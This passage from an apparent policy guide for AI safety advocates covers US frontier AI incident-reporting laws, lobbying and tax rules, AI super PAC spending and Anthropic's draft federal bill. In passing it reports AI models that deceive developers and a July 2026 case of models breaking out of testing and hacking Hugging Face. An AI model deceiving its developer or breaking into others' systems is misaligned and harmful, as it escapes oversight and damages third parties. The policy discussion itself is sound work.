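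Advocates who watched only the deadline could have missed a more important change to the definition of an incident. The June bill covered a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law follows California's narrower definition, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

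### What happened when the models broke out

The weakness became clear after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. There would have been a better argument for requiring a report under that bill, since its definition was close to the one in New York's June bill. New York's final law probably would not have required a report either, unless officials decided that the models had deceived OpenAI.

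On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI wanted to cover conduct that could get past another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". That is a useful concession, but a model could shut down a hospital's computers without revealing any information. An advocate could offer the author of a 2027 bill this wording instead:

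Critical safety incidents include cases where a frontier model, during training, testing or use, accesses another person's computer system without permission or disrupts its operation.

California's session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, which left little time to draft new legislative text. In November, Ziosi still listed better incident reporting among the state's unfinished work, along with stronger outside evaluation and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. The new two-year session starts in December 2026, so supporters of a fix have until late February to find a legislator to introduce it.

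### Influencing how states apply the laws

SB 53 lets the state enforce promises a company makes in its own safety framework. Anyone can read the framework and check whether the company is keeping them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in September 2026 and said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Two weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can bring a case under the law, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His remark was not a finding that either company had broken the law. Still, a complaint based on public documents takes few resources to prepare and gives his lawyers a starting point.

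New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In September, the state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire, and Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for large developers on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

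A new office with few staff is a good place for a researcher to offer help. The office cannot rewrite the statute's definition of an incident, but it can decide what a report must contain and require additional information. A researcher could send it a draft form tested on the summer's cases. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

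People also move between these roles. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another, Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Such moves bring expertise into government and companies, but legislators should know who employs the outside experts they rely on.

### Which research reaches state committees

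Many states have asked a committee or task force to study AI before legislating. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analyzed the 18 reports they had published. It compared the risks mentioned in each report with those in 65 research documents from a database of AI risks. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
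|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |

Research on bias and misinformation had clearly reached the committees, but research on loss of control had not. Only two or three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and many of their recommendations were for further study.

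The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The database contains documents chosen because they classify AI's risks, while many of the committees had to advise on how state agencies should use AI. Nearly all the reports also date from 2024 or earlier, long before the summer's incidents.

Committee reports are also a poor guide to which states will act. Illinois's 2024 report, like the other 17, did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet the state passed a frontier law that takes effect in 2027. The study included no report from New York, and its California report was a 2023 document on generative AI, not the later report by Newsom's experts. A legislator willing to sponsor a bill may therefore matter more than a seat on a general committee.

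Speaking to a committee is still worth an afternoon for a researcher who lives in the state. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. A researcher could start with a subject the committee already has to cover, such as the security of state computer systems, and use the Hugging Face attack to explain loss of control.

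### The executive order of December 2025

After the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, President Trump tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. On December 11 he signed an order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that gave several officials a part in opposing state laws:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
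- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state ones.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill to preempt state laws that conflict with the president's policy.

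The advisers' bill could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI, but Trump did not exempt frontier safety laws. He also asked the commerce secretary to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Companies could argue that SB 53 or the RAISE Act does this.

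The order does not cancel any state law, and agencies were slow to carry it out. The commerce secretary's list was due on March 11, 2026, but had still not appeared that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The task force has few public results. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's was the only state law Trump had named in the order, but when Axios asked whether the task force was behind the case, the department did not say. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify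 ban* (2026).

Neither case concerned frontier safety, and by early December there was no public sign of a federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The department's newer task force, announced in November, instead coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

A lawsuit can affect a state law without a final ruling. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed its law by July. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law once before Trump signed the order.

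Advocates can prepare for a legal challenge when they draft a bill. New York's amendment limits the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which MultiState thinks could help against a claim that the law regulates business elsewhere. Requiring companies to disclose facts about their tests and incidents also helps, since a court may be more suspicious of a law that requires them to publish opinions.

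### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI models cross state lines as soon as a company releases them. Trump's order warned of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would especially burden start-ups. States considered well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and testing staff that no state can match. If companies follow California's rules nationwide, people in Utah live under a policy they had no vote on.

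Frontier AI laws are unlikely to burden start-ups much, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two laws also overlap heavily, and a company that reports a safety incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York's office can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some of its own reporting requirements. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

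The alternative is a federal minimum that states can exceed, as they can with HIPAA's medical privacy rules. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Supporting a minimum is compatible with supporting federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

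The best argument for a federal minimum is that the first version of a safety law will probably contain mistakes. If Congress had copied SB 53 and displaced all state laws on the same subject, the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen outside the only incident-reporting rule in the country, and only Congress could have fixed the rule. Congress could realistically copy SB 53, since Anthropic's draft federal bill reportedly mirrors it.

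But a minimum gives companies and many Republicans less reason to support a federal bill. Preemption is the main thing they want, so refusing all of it could mean getting no national standard. An advocate could offer a conditional version:

> This Act displaces a state requirement only while a federal rule addressing the same risk is in force and protects the public at least as well.

The clause would not give companies complete certainty, because they would go to court over whether the federal rule protected people "at least as well". But it would prevent Congress from displacing state laws years before an agency had written a replacement.

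An advocate should also check that any preemption clause preserves general laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 under state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. A ban on state laws "relating to AI" could lead OpenAI to argue that such cases can't go ahead, even though the laws behind them don't mention AI.

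## Lobbying law, funding and organized opposition

Anyone may ask a legislator to change a bill, but people paid to do so may have to register as lobbyists, and tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. AI safety advocates also face critics who ask where their money comes from, and opponents with tens of millions of dollars to spend on elections.

### Who has to register as a lobbyist

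The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to people who lobby for pay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client or employer on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a message to a covered official about legislation, policy or a similar matter. Covered officials include members of Congress, their aides, White House staff and political appointees, but not most career staff at agencies. A fellow in a congressional office counts as an aide. Research counts toward the 20% if the advocate does it for use in a meeting.

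The employer registers, not the employee, and only if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, which can be one self-employed person, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a single client. Both have 45 days to register, and must then report their lobbying every quarter and their political contributions twice a year. The table applies these rules to invented cases.

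| Who | What they do | Does anyone have to register? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital security chief in Ogden | Meets Senator John Curtis's aide on her own behalf | No |
| The same security chief | Goes to several meetings because her hospital sends her | Only if she spends about 13 working days on it in three months and the hospital spends over $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter |
| A university researcher | Offers an aide technical advice without pay | No |
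| The same researcher | Takes $6,000 from an advocacy group to lobby several offices in one quarter | Yes, as a self-employed lobbyist |
| An advocacy group | Has an employee who spends half her time lobbying, at a cost of $30,000 a quarter | Yes |

Academics at public universities may not be exempt from the Act as state employees. It exempts public officials who speak in their official role, but the guidance does not treat a college or university as a government body for this purpose. Researchers also can't use federal grants to pay for lobbying. Before a meeting, they should ask their university's government relations office what it allows and tell the aide whether they are speaking for themselves or the university.

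The Act does not count articles and speeches meant for the public as lobbying contacts, according to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*. It also exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An op-ed asking Curtis to cosponsor a clause is therefore not a contact, but emailing the op-ed to his aide with the same request is. States have their own lobbying laws, so someone who does not have to register federally may still have to register in California or New York.

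### What a charity may spend

Most think tanks and research institutes are 501(c)(3) organizations, the tax category for charities. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, the organization may not support or oppose any candidate, or make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities.

By default, lobbying has no fixed limit. The IRS considers the money and time an organization devotes to it, including volunteers' time. Courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of an organization's spending, though the percentage alone does not decide a case (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service).

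Many charities can choose a numerical limit instead by filing Form 5768, but fewer than 2% of those eligible have done so. The limit depends on the organization's "exempt purpose expenditures", which are roughly what it spends on its charitable work. For an invented AI safety institute that spends $2 million a year, the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* give this result:

| Part of the budget | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
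|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

Only $62,500 of the $250,000 can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. If the institute spent $290,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $10,000, a 25% tax on the extra $40,000. It could lose its tax exemption if it normally spent more than 150% of its limit over a four-year period.

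A small institute that wants to lobby has good reason to choose this test. The test sets a clear limit of 12.5% of the institute's budget and does not count volunteers' unpaid hours. It is less attractive for a very large charity because the limit never exceeds $1 million, which is 2.5% of the budget of a charity that spends $40 million a year.

Private foundations cannot choose the numerical test for lobbying and generally owe a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying. A charity should therefore read its grant agreements before it promises to campaign for a bill.

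A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare organization, has no fixed limit on lobbying that serves its purpose. It can also support candidates, though that cannot be its main activity. Donors generally can't deduct their gifts. Some groups pair a 501(c)(3) charity with a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, does research and education, while its Action Fund sponsored California's SB 1047. The Supreme Court described this arrangement in 1983, when it upheld the limits on charities' lobbying. The two need separate accounts so that tax-deductible gifts to the charity do not pay for its partner's lobbying.

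### The line between education and lobbying

A charity can say a great deal about AI without lobbying. For charities that choose the 501(h) expenditure test, whether a message counts as lobbying depends partly on whether it concerns "specific legislation". The IRS includes both introduced bills and specific proposals that the organization supports or opposes, so a proposed 72-hour reporting clause would count even before it had a bill number.

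| What the charity does | Is it lobbying under the tax rules? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a study of how AI models broke out of tests | No |
| Publishes a balanced analysis that concludes the clause is a good idea | Usually not |
| Testifies at a committee's official request | No |
| Comments on a rule the Commerce Department has proposed | No |
| Asks Curtis's aide whether he will cosponsor the clause | Yes, direct lobbying |
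| Asks the public to phone Curtis about the clause | Yes, grassroots lobbying |

A balanced analysis may take a position, but it has to give readers enough facts to reach their own conclusions. A final line such as "Call Senator Curtis today" would probably turn it into lobbying. Charities that keep the default test should be more careful, because Chung notes that articles urging the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying under that test even if they don't name a bill.

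Advocates can lobby, but they need to know when they are doing it. A charity that discusses incident reporting in general but never asks anyone for a specific clause will stay well within its lobbying limit and may also achieve nothing. It makes more sense to ask directly and record the hours spent lobbying.

### Billionaire donors and congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

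The critics in that article worried that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to distant catastrophes. They also thought the resulting rules, such as a licensing system, could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon said the program did not pursue particular policy goals or require applicants to believe in long-term AI risks.

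Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill because a donor asked, but donors don't need to give instructions if they can choose a program whose applicants already share many of their concerns. A lawmaker who relies on one fellow for technical advice may not know which questions that fellow tends to ignore. The concern also applies to fellows with other sponsors. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

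A related criticism is that AI safety advocacy leads to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up, so it may gain from rules that burden both.

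The laws that states have passed do not fit this theory well. The main duties in California and New York apply only to the largest developers, which gives start-ups an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, and its president funds a campaign against strict state rules. The theory is more plausible for a license that every developer of an advanced model would need, or for a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws.

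### Disclosing more than the law requires

Disclosure law leaves large gaps. A group that registers to lobby has to name any organization that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward its lobbying and helps to plan it. A donor who pays for all of the lobbying but stays out of the planning can remain off the register. According to Chung, a 501(c)(4) has to report the size of large gifts to the IRS, but not the donors' names. Most charities have to give the IRS the names of their large donors, but the public does not see them.

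An advocacy group can fill most of these gaps itself. It can list its large donors and any conditions on their gifts, and say which of them own shares in AI companies. It can also refuse to let donors approve its research or bill text. For a fellow, the program should tell the office in writing who pays the salary, and the fellow should stay out of matters that directly affect that donor. A memo to an aide could end with a note like this one, from an invented group:

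> The Ogden AI Security Project wrote this memo. The Example Foundation provided 60% of our budget last year, and its founder owns shares in Anthropic. The foundation did not see the memo before we sent it. Anthropic would have to follow the rule we propose.

Disclosing a group's funders does not remove a possible bias, and it will not satisfy someone who objects to billionaires' influence on policy. But an aide who knows who the funders are can allow for that bias by asking someone with a different funder to check the group's argument. A group with several kinds of donors can also disagree with one of them without risking all its funding.

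### Company lobbying and the AI super PACs

AI companies employ their own lobbyists and hire outside firms. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to a similar amount. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects too, spent about $26 million in 2025. Totals for 2026 will be available after the companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January 2027.

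These totals leave out state-level lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public. The quarterly reports are still useful to an advocate because they name the lobbyists and often the bills they worked on. If a company has lobbied on a bill, its lobbyists may already have spoken to the aide the advocate is about to meet.

The companies' executives and investors also spend on elections through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

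The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

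Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free more of its money for campaigns.

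Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules. The super PAC did not respond to The Intercept's questions about its spending.

### What the money achieved in 2026

The two networks spent most of their money in the primaries, $50.7 million in all. The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the Assembly member behind the state's RAISE Act, ran. The table gives Sataua's figures for that race and some of the competitive November races.

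| Race | Who spent the money | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York's 12th district, primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
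| Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida's 25th district | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. More than $40 million of outside money went into the race, so it is hard to tell how much any one group affected the outcome. Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI, but other state legislators considering a bill like the RAISE Act may have learned that sponsoring one can bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

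After that, the industry became more cautious. Leading the Future had $34 million available in October but had put only $7.4 million into general-election races, mostly for safe seats. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million for future campaigns.

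In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republican Party's bad year is probably a better explanation, since the Republicans Public First supported lost too. Voters were also angry about data centers, a more local issue than AI safety. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and in South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped decide important races, so an advocate should not tell an aide that these voters demanded incident reporting.

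A high win rate can be just as misleading as a string of defeats. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI groups, said it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

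Money may influence votes more in primaries than in general elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections, but did have effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose by party.

None of this, including the $79 million figure, shows how much the money influences policy, because a super PAC can be effective without winning elections. If a member drops an AI bill out of fear of attack ads, no ad appears and there is no spending to count. White thinks this fear gives such groups much of their power in Congress, and that the crypto industry's defeats have reduced it. Researchers could test the idea for AI in the new Congress by comparing votes on AI bills between members who had AI money spent for or against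 them and similar members who did not.

An advocate without a super PAC can still reassure a nervous aide by pointing to the results in Florida and South Carolina, which show that a member can survive the industry's opposition or lose with its support. Promising the aide help from a friendly super PAC would be a mistake, since it could look like an offer of money for a vote.

### Anthropic's draft bill

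Companies can also influence a law by drafting it. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly offered members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Politico had obtained the confidential text and spoken to three people who knew about the effort.

Under the draft bill, officials could block a model's release or order it out of use only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would also override some state AI laws.

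Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check the companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained proposals the company had openly supported since June, in its Advanced AI Framework. The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

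Anthropic's threshold would use nearly the same numbers as the definition of catastrophic risk in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. In that draft, the definition determined which risks companies had to manage and disclose. Anthropic's threshold would instead limit when the government could act, and would also require the danger to be imminent.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The virus could kill far more than 50 people, but the company's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent until someone plans to make the virus. By then, the model might already be on the market. An aide could fix this by replacing "imminent" with a test of whether release would make such an attack substantially more likely.

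The payment rule would stop a company from paying more for a good result, but the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. This would be harder if the Commerce Department assigned the evaluators.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reflected the company's business interests. He thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That depends on which existing powers it would restrict, since Congress has never passed a law specifically authorizing an agency to block a model. The history of policy windows gives more support to his other concern, that a weak law would let Congress stop working on the problem.

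The best argument for the draft federal bill is that its narrow blocking power might win the votes of Republicans who, like Senator John Thune, worry about giving the executive branch too much control. That power would go beyond California's SB 53, which doesn't let the state block a model. But the bill would displace some state laws, so its supporters would need to show that people gained more protection than they lost.

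*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said within days it would revise the bill. Bores was among the critics Hashim cited, although Public First, with money from Anthropic's chief executive, had spent about $15 million to help him. His criticism is better evidence of independence than a statement on a website, but it does not prove that every group with ties to Anthropic would act as independently.

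The secrecy made things worse for Anthropic, because people first read the bill in a leak. Advocates often have to share early wording with an aide in private, which is reasonable, but they should send only text they could defend if Politico published it the next morning. They should also show it to likely critics on their own side before sending it.

### Becoming one party's cause

A policy can lose support because of who proposes it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Some Republicans considered its use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, an abuse of emergency powers. The order also covered civil rights, workers and immigration, which gave opponents many more reasons to dislike it.

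The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. Few of the attacks on the order were about its requirement that developers report the results of dangerous-capability tests to the government, but that requirement also ended when Trump revoked the order.

Republicans later revived some of the ideas under new names. Trump's 2025 AI plan gave the renamed institute a role in testing models for national security risks, and in June 2026 he signed his own order on frontier models, with a voluntary framework. Republicans were more willing to accept testing when their own president proposed it, presented it as a security measure and did not make it mandatory.

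The same danger is greater in 2027 because Democrats will control Congress and write most of the bills. If AI safety becomes known as a Democratic cause, a Republican who privately supports the reporting clause may find it harder to vote for. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and a later Republican majority could repeal what they pass.

An advocate can reduce the risk by finding a Republican sponsor before the text is final and letting that member change something important. The clause should also stand alone, so that it does not fail with an unrelated provision. In public, the advocate can thank members of both parties for specific votes, such as Curtis's vote against the moratorium, and avoid attacking either party as a whole. Separate Democratic and Republican super PACs have not solved the problem for either AI network, and a Republican may not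 want to owe a vote to one of them.

Advocates who always try to please both parties may also never get a mandatory rule, because some Republicans in the September talks would accept only voluntary testing. If most Republicans refuse, it can be better to help Democrats pass a strong bill in one chamber and then negotiate from it. Advocates should still keep meeting Republican offices, because aides who have worked on the details will be easier to approach when a crisis changes their members' minds.

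## Comparing channels and measuring results

Few advocates have time for every channel, so they have to guess where an hour of work would do the most good. Writing the guesses as a calculation makes them easier to check. Afterwards, advocates need a way to tell whether their work caused a change in a policy's text or only coincided with it.

### Estimating influence per hour

A simple estimate multiplies three guesses and divides by the time spent:

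> Influence per hour = (chance that the decision is live × change in the chance of the desired text × value of that text) ÷ hours

A decision is live if officials will make it in the period the advocate cares about, which here is the next two years. The change in chance is the chance of getting the text with the advocate's work minus the chance without it. Suppose the full 72-hour reporting clause in federal law has a value of 10,000 units.

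The table compares four ways to spend the time. Every input is an assumption.

| | Op-ed for Senator Curtis | Proposal for the defense bill (NDAA) | Rulemaking comment | Testimony in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired text | The full federal clause | A clause for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon | A better definition of "covered incident" | Break-ins added to SB 53's incident reports |
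| Chance that the decision is live (assumed) | 30% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Change in the chance of the text (assumed) | 0.2 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value in units (assumed) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours (assumed) | 25 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Influence per hour | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

For the op-ed, 0.30 × 0.002 × 10,000 gives 6 units, and dividing by 25 hours gives 0.24.

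The comment ranks last because Congress would first have to pass the clause, and the Commerce Department would then have to propose a rule. Once the department publishes that proposal, the chance that the decision is live rises from 10% to about 100%. With nothing else changed, the comment's score rises to 1.9, about four times the score for testimony. An advocate should therefore check whether a decision is live before guessing at anything else. This is usually easy to learn from an aide or the Federal Register.

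Each channel's effect on the chance that the text becomes law is much harder to estimate. Experiments have measured readers' opinions and legislators' votes and cosponsorships, but not whether particular words became law. If the op-ed raised that chance by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.2, it would score 0.48, slightly more than testimony. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so the table can't show which of two channels with similar scores is better.

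A text can also have negative value. The funder Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad for society in the long run, which it called "sign uncertainty". Suppose the California change has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, perhaps because trivial reports would bury the serious ones. Its expected value then falls from 3,000 units to 1,200, and testimony drops from first place to last, at 0.18.

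### Crowded channels and cheap channels

Advocates can gain an advantage by moving hours from a crowded channel to a neglected one, but the advantage shrinks when other people notice it. An aide may spend an afternoon on a proposed definition if it is the only one they receive, but will probably skim the proposals if there are forty.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), advises people to answer government consultations because so few submissions mention the worst risks. Of 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, 15 contained the word "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". A reader who used an AI model to search for related ideas found that 108 submissions, or 7%, discussed loss of control or something similar. A submission on the subject would still have been unusual,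 but it won't be next time if several hundred readers take Segerie's advice.

Adding advocates to a channel doesn't always make it less effective. Some funders worry that one group's meetings take time from a better group. A former staff member of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that closed in 2025, disputes this in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, visited a CAIP event where students demonstrated AI risks, and he later went to other AI safety events. One example proves little, but hearing from several independent groups may well persuade an office that an issue matters. Groups do compete for seats at a hearing and for an aide's time to compare rival versions of a clause, because both are fixed.

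A channel that takes little effort may also achieve little. ControlAI's British supporters have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to about 5 to 10 lawmakers signing its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. If each email took two minutes, supporters spent about 330 hours in total, or 33 to 67 hours per signature. ControlAI's roughly three UK advisers gathered most of its other signatures in 16 months. If they each worked 1,800 hours a year, they spent roughly 60 hours per signature.

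By this estimate, two-minute emails did not clearly take less time per result than briefings. The emails may still have been worth sending, since most of the supporters who sent them would not have briefed a lawmaker instead. But advocates should compare channels by the time spent per result, because a quick channel is no use if it has no effect.

### The Center for AI Policy's record

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group planned to turn ideas into legislative text, lobby for that text immediately, and tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block any system with an inadequate audit.

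In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a detailed account of its work. The table separates what CAIP did from what changed as a result.

| Kind of result | What CAIP reported | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 406 congressional meetings, 46 media appearances, 20 events, 14 research papers, 15 proposals for must-pass bills | Calendars, articles and copies of the proposals |
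| Changes in text | Three offices accepted edits to their draft bills | Drafts from before and after CAIP's suggestions |
| Changes in law | None | The enacted text |

The outputs are impressive for a group that averaged about six full-time staff over less than two years. They show that CAIP's staff worked hard and could get into offices. The accepted edits are better evidence of influence because someone outside CAIP had to agree to them. According to Green-Lowe, the edits would have expanded a safety office's powers and protected its officials' financial independence, among other things.

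None of the edited bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is fair, since few bills of any kind became law. But because the bills failed, nobody knows whether the edits would have survived a markup or a negotiation between the chambers.

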